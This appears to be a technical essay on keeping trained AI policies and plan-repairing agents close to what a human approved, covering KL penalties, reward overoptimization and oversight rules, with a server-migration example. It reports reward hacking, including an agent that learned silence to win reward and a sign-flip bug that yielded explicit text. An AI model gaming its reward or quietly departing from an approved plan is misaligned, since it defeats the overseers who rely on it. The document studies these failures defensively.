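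The guarantee is very conservative. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 1, C is 39,600, so guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 requires a divergence of at most 0.000025 nats in every situation. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that this would make the steps tiny, and in practice they limited the average divergence instead of the largest. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proved a weaker guarantee for the average. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the original bound to language models and notes that it holds whichever policy comes first in the divergence.

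The average divergence can be small even when the policy changes greatly in a rare situation. Suppose the tape drive fails in one server move out of 1,000, and the reference policy then continues without a backup 1% of the time. A new policy that always continues without a backup after a failure has a divergence of 4.6 nats in that situation. If nothing else changes, the average divergence over all moves is 0.005 nats.

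Trust regions also allow drift, because each update starts from the latest policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when nothing tied the policy to its starting point. An approver who cares about one policy needs a limit measured from that policy. The trust-region bound also protects only the reward, so it doesn't protect a precaution that the reward leaves out.

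### The penalty in training from human feedback

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a fixed reference. People compared pieces of text written by a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which ones they would prefer. The researchers then trained the language model to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

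where r(x, y) is the predicted reward for response y to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the reference is often the model as it was after learning from examples of good responses.

For each prompt, this objective equals a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π\*), where

π\*(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

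The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the server example, suppose the reward model favours speed and does not account for second copies.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up to a disk | 1 | 90% | 93.7% | 37.7% |
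| Ask the engineer | 0 | 9% | 3.4% | 0.03% |
| Continue without a backup | 2 | 1% | 2.8% | 62.2% |

With the strong penalty, the policy hardly moves. With the weak one, it usually skips the backup, although its divergence is only 2.2 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, 10 nats for cheerful continuations of a story and 6 for vivid ones. Each continuation was 24 tokens long. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness. Without the penalty, the model could get high rewards by writing repetitive nonsense.

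A programming error then showed that staying close to the reference could preserve a model's grammar without preserving anything the researchers cared about more. The error reversed the sign of the reward, and also the sign of the penalty in a way that still kept the model close to natural language. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, however innocent the prompt. The text was fluent, but the researchers called it "maximally bad output". They were asleep while this happened and found out when training had finished.

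### What closeness guarantees about a rare event

If the reference policy π₀ never produces some bad event, neither does any policy π with a finite KL(π ‖ π₀). Giving the event any probability would mean dividing by zero in the formula, making the divergence infinite. This is the strongest guarantee KL divergence offers, but it rarely applies to language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that they usually give every token some probability, so even an absurd response is extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

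Suppose instead that the reference produces the event with probability p and the new policy with probability q. One can split the divergence into three parts, as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) does in a proof about successful and unsuccessful responses. One part depends only on p and q. The others measure how the policies differ among responses that include the event and among responses that don't. Neither can be negative, so a budget b on the whole divergence implies

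q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ b

The table shows the largest q this allows.

| Budget | If p is one in a million | If p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

With a budget of 0.1 nats, a policy can make a one-in-a-million event about 12,000 times as likely. If the event were a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, its maximum permitted probability would fall only by about half, because the maximum depends on the logarithm of the reference probability. With a budget of 13.8 nats, a policy can make the one-in-a-million event certain. A policy can reach these limits exactly by raising the event's probability and scaling down the probabilities of all other outcomes by the same factor.

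Most policies within a budget are much safer than this worst case. Gao and colleagues also studied "best-of-n" sampling, in which a model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. When n is 60,000, the divergence is about 10 nats. If one response in a million is disastrous, the chance that the 60,000 include at least one disaster is about 6%, so the chosen response is disastrous at most 6% of the time, compared with 76% in the worst case. Best-of-n can never make a response more than n times as likely, whereas a limit on KL divergence restricts only the average logarithm of such ratios. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different training methods, and note that a tiny, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially within a small budget.

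### One action or a whole episode

A divergence budget is hard to interpret unless we know whether it covers one action or everything the executor does. The divergence over a whole episode is the sum of the divergences at each action, averaged over the episodes that the new policy produces. Ziegler and colleagues' budget of 10 nats covered a whole continuation, which works out to about 0.4 nats per token. Trust regions limit the divergence per situation. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model to work with catalytic materials, averages the divergence over the tokens of each response.

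Suppose an executor takes 100 actions, and the reference has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster at each one. The chance over the episode is then about one in 10,000. A limit of 0.1 nats could mean three things.

| What the 0.1 nats limits | Largest chance of a disaster during the episode |
|---|---|
| The whole episode | 2.3% |
| Each action separately | 70% |
| The average per action | 100% |

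An approver should therefore set the budget for the whole episode. The rare-event formula then covers anything that can happen during the episode, including the outcome of many small actions. But a tight budget leaves a long-running executor little room to improve.

### Errors in the reward

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move before an imperfect reward model starts to mislead it. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model took the place of people. Its scores counted as the true reward, and smaller models learned to imitate it. The researchers then trained language models to please the smaller models. The true reward first rose and then fell, roughly as

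R = d × (a − b × ln d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models delayed the decline and led to a higher peak. More preference data also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for its effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

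The KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. At any given divergence, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so adding it was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty is useful for setting how far the policy moves from the approved one, but it doesn't make the changes better.

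In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed that a small divergence may not limit the reward a policy can gain from errors if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large ones are not very rare. Suppose the reference policy has a probability of 1/t² of producing a response that scores above t. A new policy could raise the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000. This adds about 10 to the average score and 0.01 nats to the divergence. Producing scores above a million once in 100,000 responses would raise the average by as much, but add only 0.00015 nats. A policy that produces ever more extreme responses, ever more rarely, can raise its average score without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

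If the high scores are mistakes, the users gain nothing, because nearly all the responses are the same as before. But Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the best policy's true value without limit. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would fool one of the models. Using the best example they found in 1% of responses would add over 13 nats of divergence from the approved policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Limiting the size of the reward also removes the problem. Even with heavy-tailed errors, the rare-event formula still holds, so strange responses remain few, and an approver has to worry about what those few could do.

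### Imitating a trusted person

The reference policy is often an imitation of people the approver trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. Suppose the engineer would never erase A without a second copy, but a model trained on her work gives this action a one-in-a-million chance. The model is still an excellent imitation, and a new policy can be close to it. But if the new policy takes the action even once in a million moves, its divergence from the engineer is infinite.

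The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues considered an ideal imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of what the person does, giving shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit all the past data, so the imitator can't rule out the second. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy can then maximize reward for the rest of its life after the event, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. This total doesn't depend on how careful the person was, and it grows extremely slowly with more training data.

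No real system can run this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It started from Mixtral's behaviour and was allowed to diverge from it by 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and a blank reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the agent's first few silences. After those, even Mixtral was likely to stay silent, so further silence added almost no divergence. Another language model compared the transcripts and judged the original Mixtral better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%.

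Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget had less divergence per token, but the agents were silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers track total divergence. The experiment supports their explanation of how an agent can exploit a predictable pattern, though a silent teacher is much less harmful than the disasters their theory describes.

They also propose an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the person's behaviour. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays within a given budget of this imitator also stays within that budget of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, but the idea suits the server move, where an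 executor facing an unfamiliar failure could ask the engineer instead of guessing.

### Small changes that add up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied what happens when small changes in actions lead to very different situations. In one of their simulations, a program gave insulin to patients with diabetes. Its reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learned to give slightly less each time. Each decision was close to the reference policy's, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

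Suppose the reference policy chooses a low dose half the time and the new policy chooses it 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.02 nats per decision, which adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 decisions. A limit on the average divergence per action would not account for this total.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which averages the ratio of the two frequencies rather than its logarithm, so it grows much faster when the new policy does things the reference rarely does. They proved that if the flawed reward correlates with the true one under the reference policy, the gain in the flawed reward and this divergence together give a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. When that bound is positive, the new policy is better than the reference.

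The table shows the true reward in three simulations, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

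Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the χ² penalty clearly improved on the reference in all three. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which a designer who can't observe the true reward would have trouble finding. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited situations. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to diverge for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Such agents now do much of the work that an approver would want to control.

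### Training with and without the penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning can stay close to its starting point without a KL penalty. They trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Some copies learned from fixed examples and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success. Both methods improved performance on the new task, but the copies that learned from examples lost much more of their ability on unrelated tests.

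The divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images, and 71% in the language models. The training method seemed to affect forgetting only through this divergence. Training the toy model on the correct examples closest to what it already did made it forget even less than reinforcement learning did.

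Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning selecting from the model's own responses. When the reward is either right or wrong, the closest policy that always succeeds keeps only the reference's successful responses, in their original proportions. If the reference succeeds 20% of the time, this policy is 1.6 nats away and makes no response more than five times as likely. A one-in-a-million disaster becomes at most a five-in-a-million one, although the rare-event formula would allow 15% at that distance. They prove that training reaches the closest successful policy, but only under simplifying conditions.

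This is some of the best evidence that choosing the closest solution preserves things nobody asked it to preserve, which is the main argument for staying close to an approved plan. But the tests measured general abilities, not precautions, and the models were small. Other studies found a looser connection between divergence and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation was 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close on a new task protects old behaviour only if the new data resemble the old. Guaranteeing the old behaviour requires measuring the divergence in the old situations.

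Some recent training recipes drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and university researchers in China, describes a system for training models to solve mathematical problems through long reasoning. It omits the penalty because such a model may need to move far from its starting point. Its reward also comes from checking the final answer, which is harder to fool than a reward model. The trained model scored 50% on a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for a simpler method the team tried first, but the paper doesn't report how much of the gain came from dropping the penalty. *UloRL* (2025) and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) also omit it. *LamPO* (2026), another method for reasoning models, keeps it, as does CatalyticMLLM, whose developers wanted to prevent "exploitative outputs". Published recipes don't show whether the leading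 companies use the penalty for their own models.

DAPO still restrains each update. Training stops encouraging a response token once its probability has risen by 28%, so a token with a 1% chance can rise to about 1.3%. But the next update starts from the new value, so after 54 such increases a one-in-a-million token would have a probability above 50%. In practice, training can only reinforce responses the model produces. DAPO samples 8,192 responses per round, so a one-in-a-million response would appear about once every 122 rounds.

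A policy trained without the penalty can still stay close to the starting model, as Shenfeld and colleagues' results show. But the penalty is the objective's only connection to that model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that removing it can lead to forgetting. Nothing in the objective would then limit the divergence, so an approver would have to measure it after training.

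### Who approved the reference

A reference policy hasn't been approved in the way a plan has. The server engineer read six steps and accepted them. A reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes. Its developers may have tested it, but nobody could have approved what it does in each situation, because there are too many. They keep the new policy close to it mainly so that the text stays coherent and the reward model stays reliable. They are free to drop the penalty when it hinders training, whereas an executor isn't free to ignore an approved plan.

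A policy also already specifies what to do after a failure. If the tape drive breaks, a learned executor doesn't have to repair a plan, because the policy gives it a next action. Staying close to the reference preserves its faults as well as its strengths, so whether that action is acceptable depends on how the reference behaves after such a failure, which may never have come up in testing.

An approver could still approve a reference policy for one property at a time. To be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million, she would need about three million disaster-free test episodes, drawn from the conditions the executor will meet. If she would accept a chance of one in 1,000 after further training, the rare-event formula lets the policy move at most 0.006 nats from the reference over the whole episode. This limit is the counterpart of the safe radius for plans. Ziegler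 and colleagues' models moved a thousand times as far from their reference policy to write 24 tokens.

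## When to repair, replan or ask again

Limiting an executor to small changes makes sense only if staying close to the approved plan has some benefit. Researchers disagree about what that benefit is, and their answers affect when an executor should repair the plan, make a new one or ask again.

### Why stability has value

Fox and colleagues treated stability as valuable in its own right. They argued that a stable plan is easier on human observers, puts less strain on the executor and lets other agents predict what will happen. William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati had argued in 2005 that the important thing is to honour commitments. With Talamadupula and colleagues, they later listed several kinds of commitment. An agent may have a deadline or a budget, it may already have paid to set something up, or other agents may have built their plans around its plan.

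They illustrate the difference with planetary rovers. If a rock blocks a rover's path and the rover has to react at once, planning a new route works better than trying to salvage the old one. But if a second rover is relying on the first to send its results to Earth, the new plan must still include that transmission.

The experiments favour Cushing and Kambhampati's view. In the warehouse tests, the plans most similar to the original generally broke the most promises to other agents. Babli and colleagues note that they were the first to test Fox's argument about other agents, and in their trials preserving actions hardly helped the second agent. Stability can also lengthen the first agent's plan without helping the second. In one delivery trial, the second agent lost no time whichever method the first one used, but replanning made the first agent's plan 137 time units shorter than the original,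 while both kinds of repair made it 240 units longer.

When agents plan together, repair may also require less communication than planning again from scratch, as Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček (2012) proposed in *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments*.

An approver also relies on the plan, so honouring commitments includes honouring what she approved. Keeping the new plan similar to the old one helps preserve what she approved but can't state.

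### Putting a price on change

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* turns the dispute into a calculation. Its model charges a price σ for each unit of plan distance, to represent the trouble that a change causes other people. The executor compares three values:

- Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × D_R(d)
- Replan: V − c_P − σ × D_P
- Hand the plan back, or give up: W

V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. Repairing costs c_R and replanning costs c_P. D_R and D_P are the distances of the repaired plan and the new plan from the old one. The damage d is the share of the remaining steps that have failed or depend on a failed step.

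As the damage grows, repair takes more work, gives a worse plan and changes more steps, while the value of replanning stays the same. Repair is therefore best up to some level of damage. Beyond that, the executor should replan or hand the plan back, whichever has the higher value. If the penalty for changing the plan is high enough, repair is better than replanning at every level of damage.

The table uses the paper's example numbers. A 30-step plan is worth 40, and handing the plan back is worth 30. A new plan costs 3 to make and has a distance of 24.

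| Price per unit of distance | Repair if the damage is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | Replan |
| 0.25 | 65% | Replan |
| 0.5 | 64% | Hand back |
| 1 | 54% | Hand back |

At first, a higher penalty for each change to the approved plan favours repair over replanning, because a new plan changes more. Once the penalty makes a new plan worth less than handing the old one back, raising it further makes the executor ask sooner.

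Putting a price on distance from the approved plan can justify repairing that plan even when a new one would be better. Suppose a new plan would be $60 better than the repaired one, after subtracting the cost of making each, but 20 units further from the approved plan. Repair is still the better choice if each unit of distance costs other people more than $3. Without such a price, an executor that can plan at almost no cost should replan after nearly every disturbance. The price therefore matters more as language models make planning cheaper. This supports Cushing and Kambhampati's view that an old plan is valuable mainly because others rely on it.

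The model is theoretical, and the paper's numerical tests check its mathematics, not the behaviour of real agents. People have to set σ, and measuring Δ requires occasionally running both repair and replanning on the same failure. W should include the burden of interrupting the approver.

In the server move, a penalty on distance still ranks R1 above R2 unless Δ includes the loss of the second copy.

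### How far one failure spreads

The damage depends on how the steps are connected. If a plan has n steps and any one of them is equally likely to fail, the average number of steps that a single failure puts in doubt is

1 + R/n

where R is the number of ordered pairs in which the second step depends on the first, directly or through other steps. Six steps in a row have 15 such pairs, so one failure puts 3.5 steps in doubt on average. Two separate chains of three steps have six pairs, and the average is 2. A plan with parallel parts can therefore lose more steps before replanning becomes the better choice.

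The approved server plan has a chain of two tape steps and a chain of four other steps. Together they contain seven pairs in which one step depends on another, so a failed step puts an average of about 2.2 steps in doubt, counting itself. If the engineer makes a second checked copy a precondition of erasing A, the erasure also depends on both tape steps, which raises the number of pairs to nine and the average to 2.5. A tape drive failure then puts the erasure in doubt as well as the two tape steps. An executor without her rule will underestimate how much of the plan the failure affects.

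The formula counts the steps the executor has to reconsider, including those it doesn't have to change. For example, once a disk backup has replaced the tape, the erasure can go ahead as planned.

Checking how far the damage extends also takes time, and is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose two levels of damage are equally likely. At the lower level, repair is worth 4 more than the best alternative, and at the higher level it is worth 2 less. Repairing without checking gains an average of 1 over the alternative. Checking first gains an average of 2, because the executor then repairs only at the lower level. The executor should therefore check if doing so reduces that gain by less than 1.

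### A test on travel plans

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of revising a travel itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. Each case included the traveller's request and an itinerary they had accepted. Of the 500 cases with a single disruption, 375 had a valid repair. In the other 125, the loss of a required hotel made the request impossible, and the correct response was to report this. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all had a valid repair.

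The researchers tested three strategies:

- **Full replanning:** A language model extracted the requirements from the request, and a constraint solver built a new itinerary without trying to match the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair:** IPyHOPPER, the program that replans the smallest affected task first, repaired the itinerary without a language model.
- **Local editing:** A language model added, replaced or deleted individual items.

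They counted changes in "slots", such as the flight on a route, the hotel in a city or the attractions on a day. The table gives the results for single disruptions. The last two columns cover only successful repairs.

| Strategy and model | Overall success | Valid repairs | Correct refusals | Average edits | Slots preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 6.6 | 65% |
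| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 90.1% | 68.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 88.5% | 98.4% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 95.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 84.8% | 100% | 1.0 | 92% |
| Local editing, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 73.3% | 48.0% | 1.0 | 92% |

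The best replanner and hierarchical repair differed by one success in 500, but replanning changed far more of the itinerary. On the 346 itineraries that both repaired, replanning averaged 6.8 edits and hierarchical repair 1.0, so easier cases don't explain the difference in edits.

With several disruptions at once, replanning had a small lead.

| Strategy and model | Valid repairs | Average edits | Slots preserved |
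|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.5% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 84.0% | 9.0 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |
| Local editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.5% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 2.2 | 86% |

In these cases, hierarchical repair and local editing made as many edits on average as there were lost items, so their successful repairs changed only what had become unavailable.

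*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* describes replanning's lead here as consistent with the paper's threshold, since several disruptions do more damage than one. This is weak support for the threshold because only the strongest replanner beat hierarchical repair, by eight cases in 200, and the researchers did not match the groups of cases for difficulty.

The results better support trying repair first and replanning only if it fails. Of the 200 itineraries with several disruptions, the best replanner repaired 186, hierarchical repair fixed 178, and both succeeded on 167, so at least one succeeded on 197. The same calculation gives 373 of 375 for single disruptions. An executor that could recognize invalid repairs could get these results while making large changes only when small ones had failed.

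Finding small edits sometimes took a lot of computation. Local editing used about 19,000 to 68,000 tokens per case on average, compared with roughly 900 to 1,600 for replanning. Hierarchical repair usually took about two seconds, but it hit the five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases with several disruptions.

A valid itinerary had to meet the request's trip requirements, the traveller's stated needs and preferences, and the budget. It also had to use options in the database, with times and places that fitted together. These checks covered only written requirements, so if a traveller had accepted a hotel because a friend was staying there, any other hotel that met the request would have passed. Replanning replaced about a third of the accepted arrangements after a single disruption, so it had many more chances than repair did to break an unwritten requirement. The benchmark doesn't show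 how often that would happen, because no traveller judged the results.

### Small repairs that add up

Yuan and colleagues presented multiple disruptions together, whereas an executor often meets them one after another. Suppose a trip has ten bookings, and the executor replaces two after each of five disruptions. Each repair keeps 80% of the latest itinerary, but the traveller could end up with none of the original bookings.

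For the action count, if π₀ is the approved plan and πₖ the plan after k repairs,

D(π₀, πₖ) ≤ D(π₀, π₁) + D(π₁, π₂) + … + D(πₖ₋₁, πₖ)

If the budget b applies to each repair separately, a plan repaired k times can end up as far as k × b from the approved one. The approver should therefore measure the budget from the last plan she approved, much as a limit on how far a learned policy can change should be measured from a fixed reference.

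The comparison also has to include completed steps. Suppose the executor skips the tape backup and then compares only the remaining steps with the approved plan. Steps 3 to 6 match, so the distance appears to be 0 even though the backup is missing.

If the approver accepts a repaired plan, later repairs start from that version. When she reviews the next repair, she should see every change since the version she last approved, because the latest edit might look harmless even if earlier ones don't.

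In the price model, repeated repairs build up "patch debt" until a new plan is worth making. The model assumes that each repair makes the plan a little more awkward to run, although a repair can also simplify it. A new plan clears the debt but usually moves the executor further from what the approver saw, so it is a natural time to ask her again.

The model also implies that an executor should tolerate small problems when every revision carries a fixed penalty. This makes sense for a slightly slow route, but it would be dangerous if someone had overwritten the backup tape and the next step was to erase A.

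### Combining limits on the executor

The table shows how five possible limits would work in the server move if the engineer used each one alone. The executor otherwise chooses the repair with the smallest action count.

| Limit | Response to the tape drive failure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance budget of 4 | Runs R1 | Doesn't consider why a step matters |
| Protected tape steps | Finds no repair | Rules out the disk backup too |
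| Two checked copies when A is erased | Runs R2 | Accepts a disk inside server B |
| Duty to report changes | Runs R1 and tells the engineer | She may read the report after A is gone |
| Duty to stop after any failure | Leaves A alone and asks | Interrupts her for every fault |

Several of these weaknesses disappear when she combines the limits:

1. Whenever A is erased, two checked copies must exist on separate machines.
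2. The plan, including completed steps, must stay within a distance of 4 from the last version she approved.
3. Among the repairs that meet both conditions, the executor chooses the closest.
4. Before erasing A, it reports every change and where the copies are, and gives her time to object.
5. If no repair qualifies, or it can't tell whether one does, it leaves A alone and asks.

She can also protect a few steps she wants to keep for reasons she can't explain, but protecting too many would bring back the constant interruptions.

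When the tape drive fails, the executor now chooses R2 if the disk is outside server B. R2's distance is 4, so it just fits the budget. The engineer hears about the disk while A still exists.

If no suitable disk is available, the executor has to ask. It can still copy A to B and check B while it waits, because neither step destroys anything.

Suppose the executor uses R2, and someone overwrites the disk backup after the service has moved to B. The executor could repeat the disk backup and the check, giving a plan at a distance of only 2 from R2. But the completed plan would lack two approved steps and contain four new ones, for a distance of 6 from the plan the engineer approved. The executor therefore has to ask her, even though the repair would restore the second copy. She would probably agree, but she might first want to know why she lost two backups in one night.
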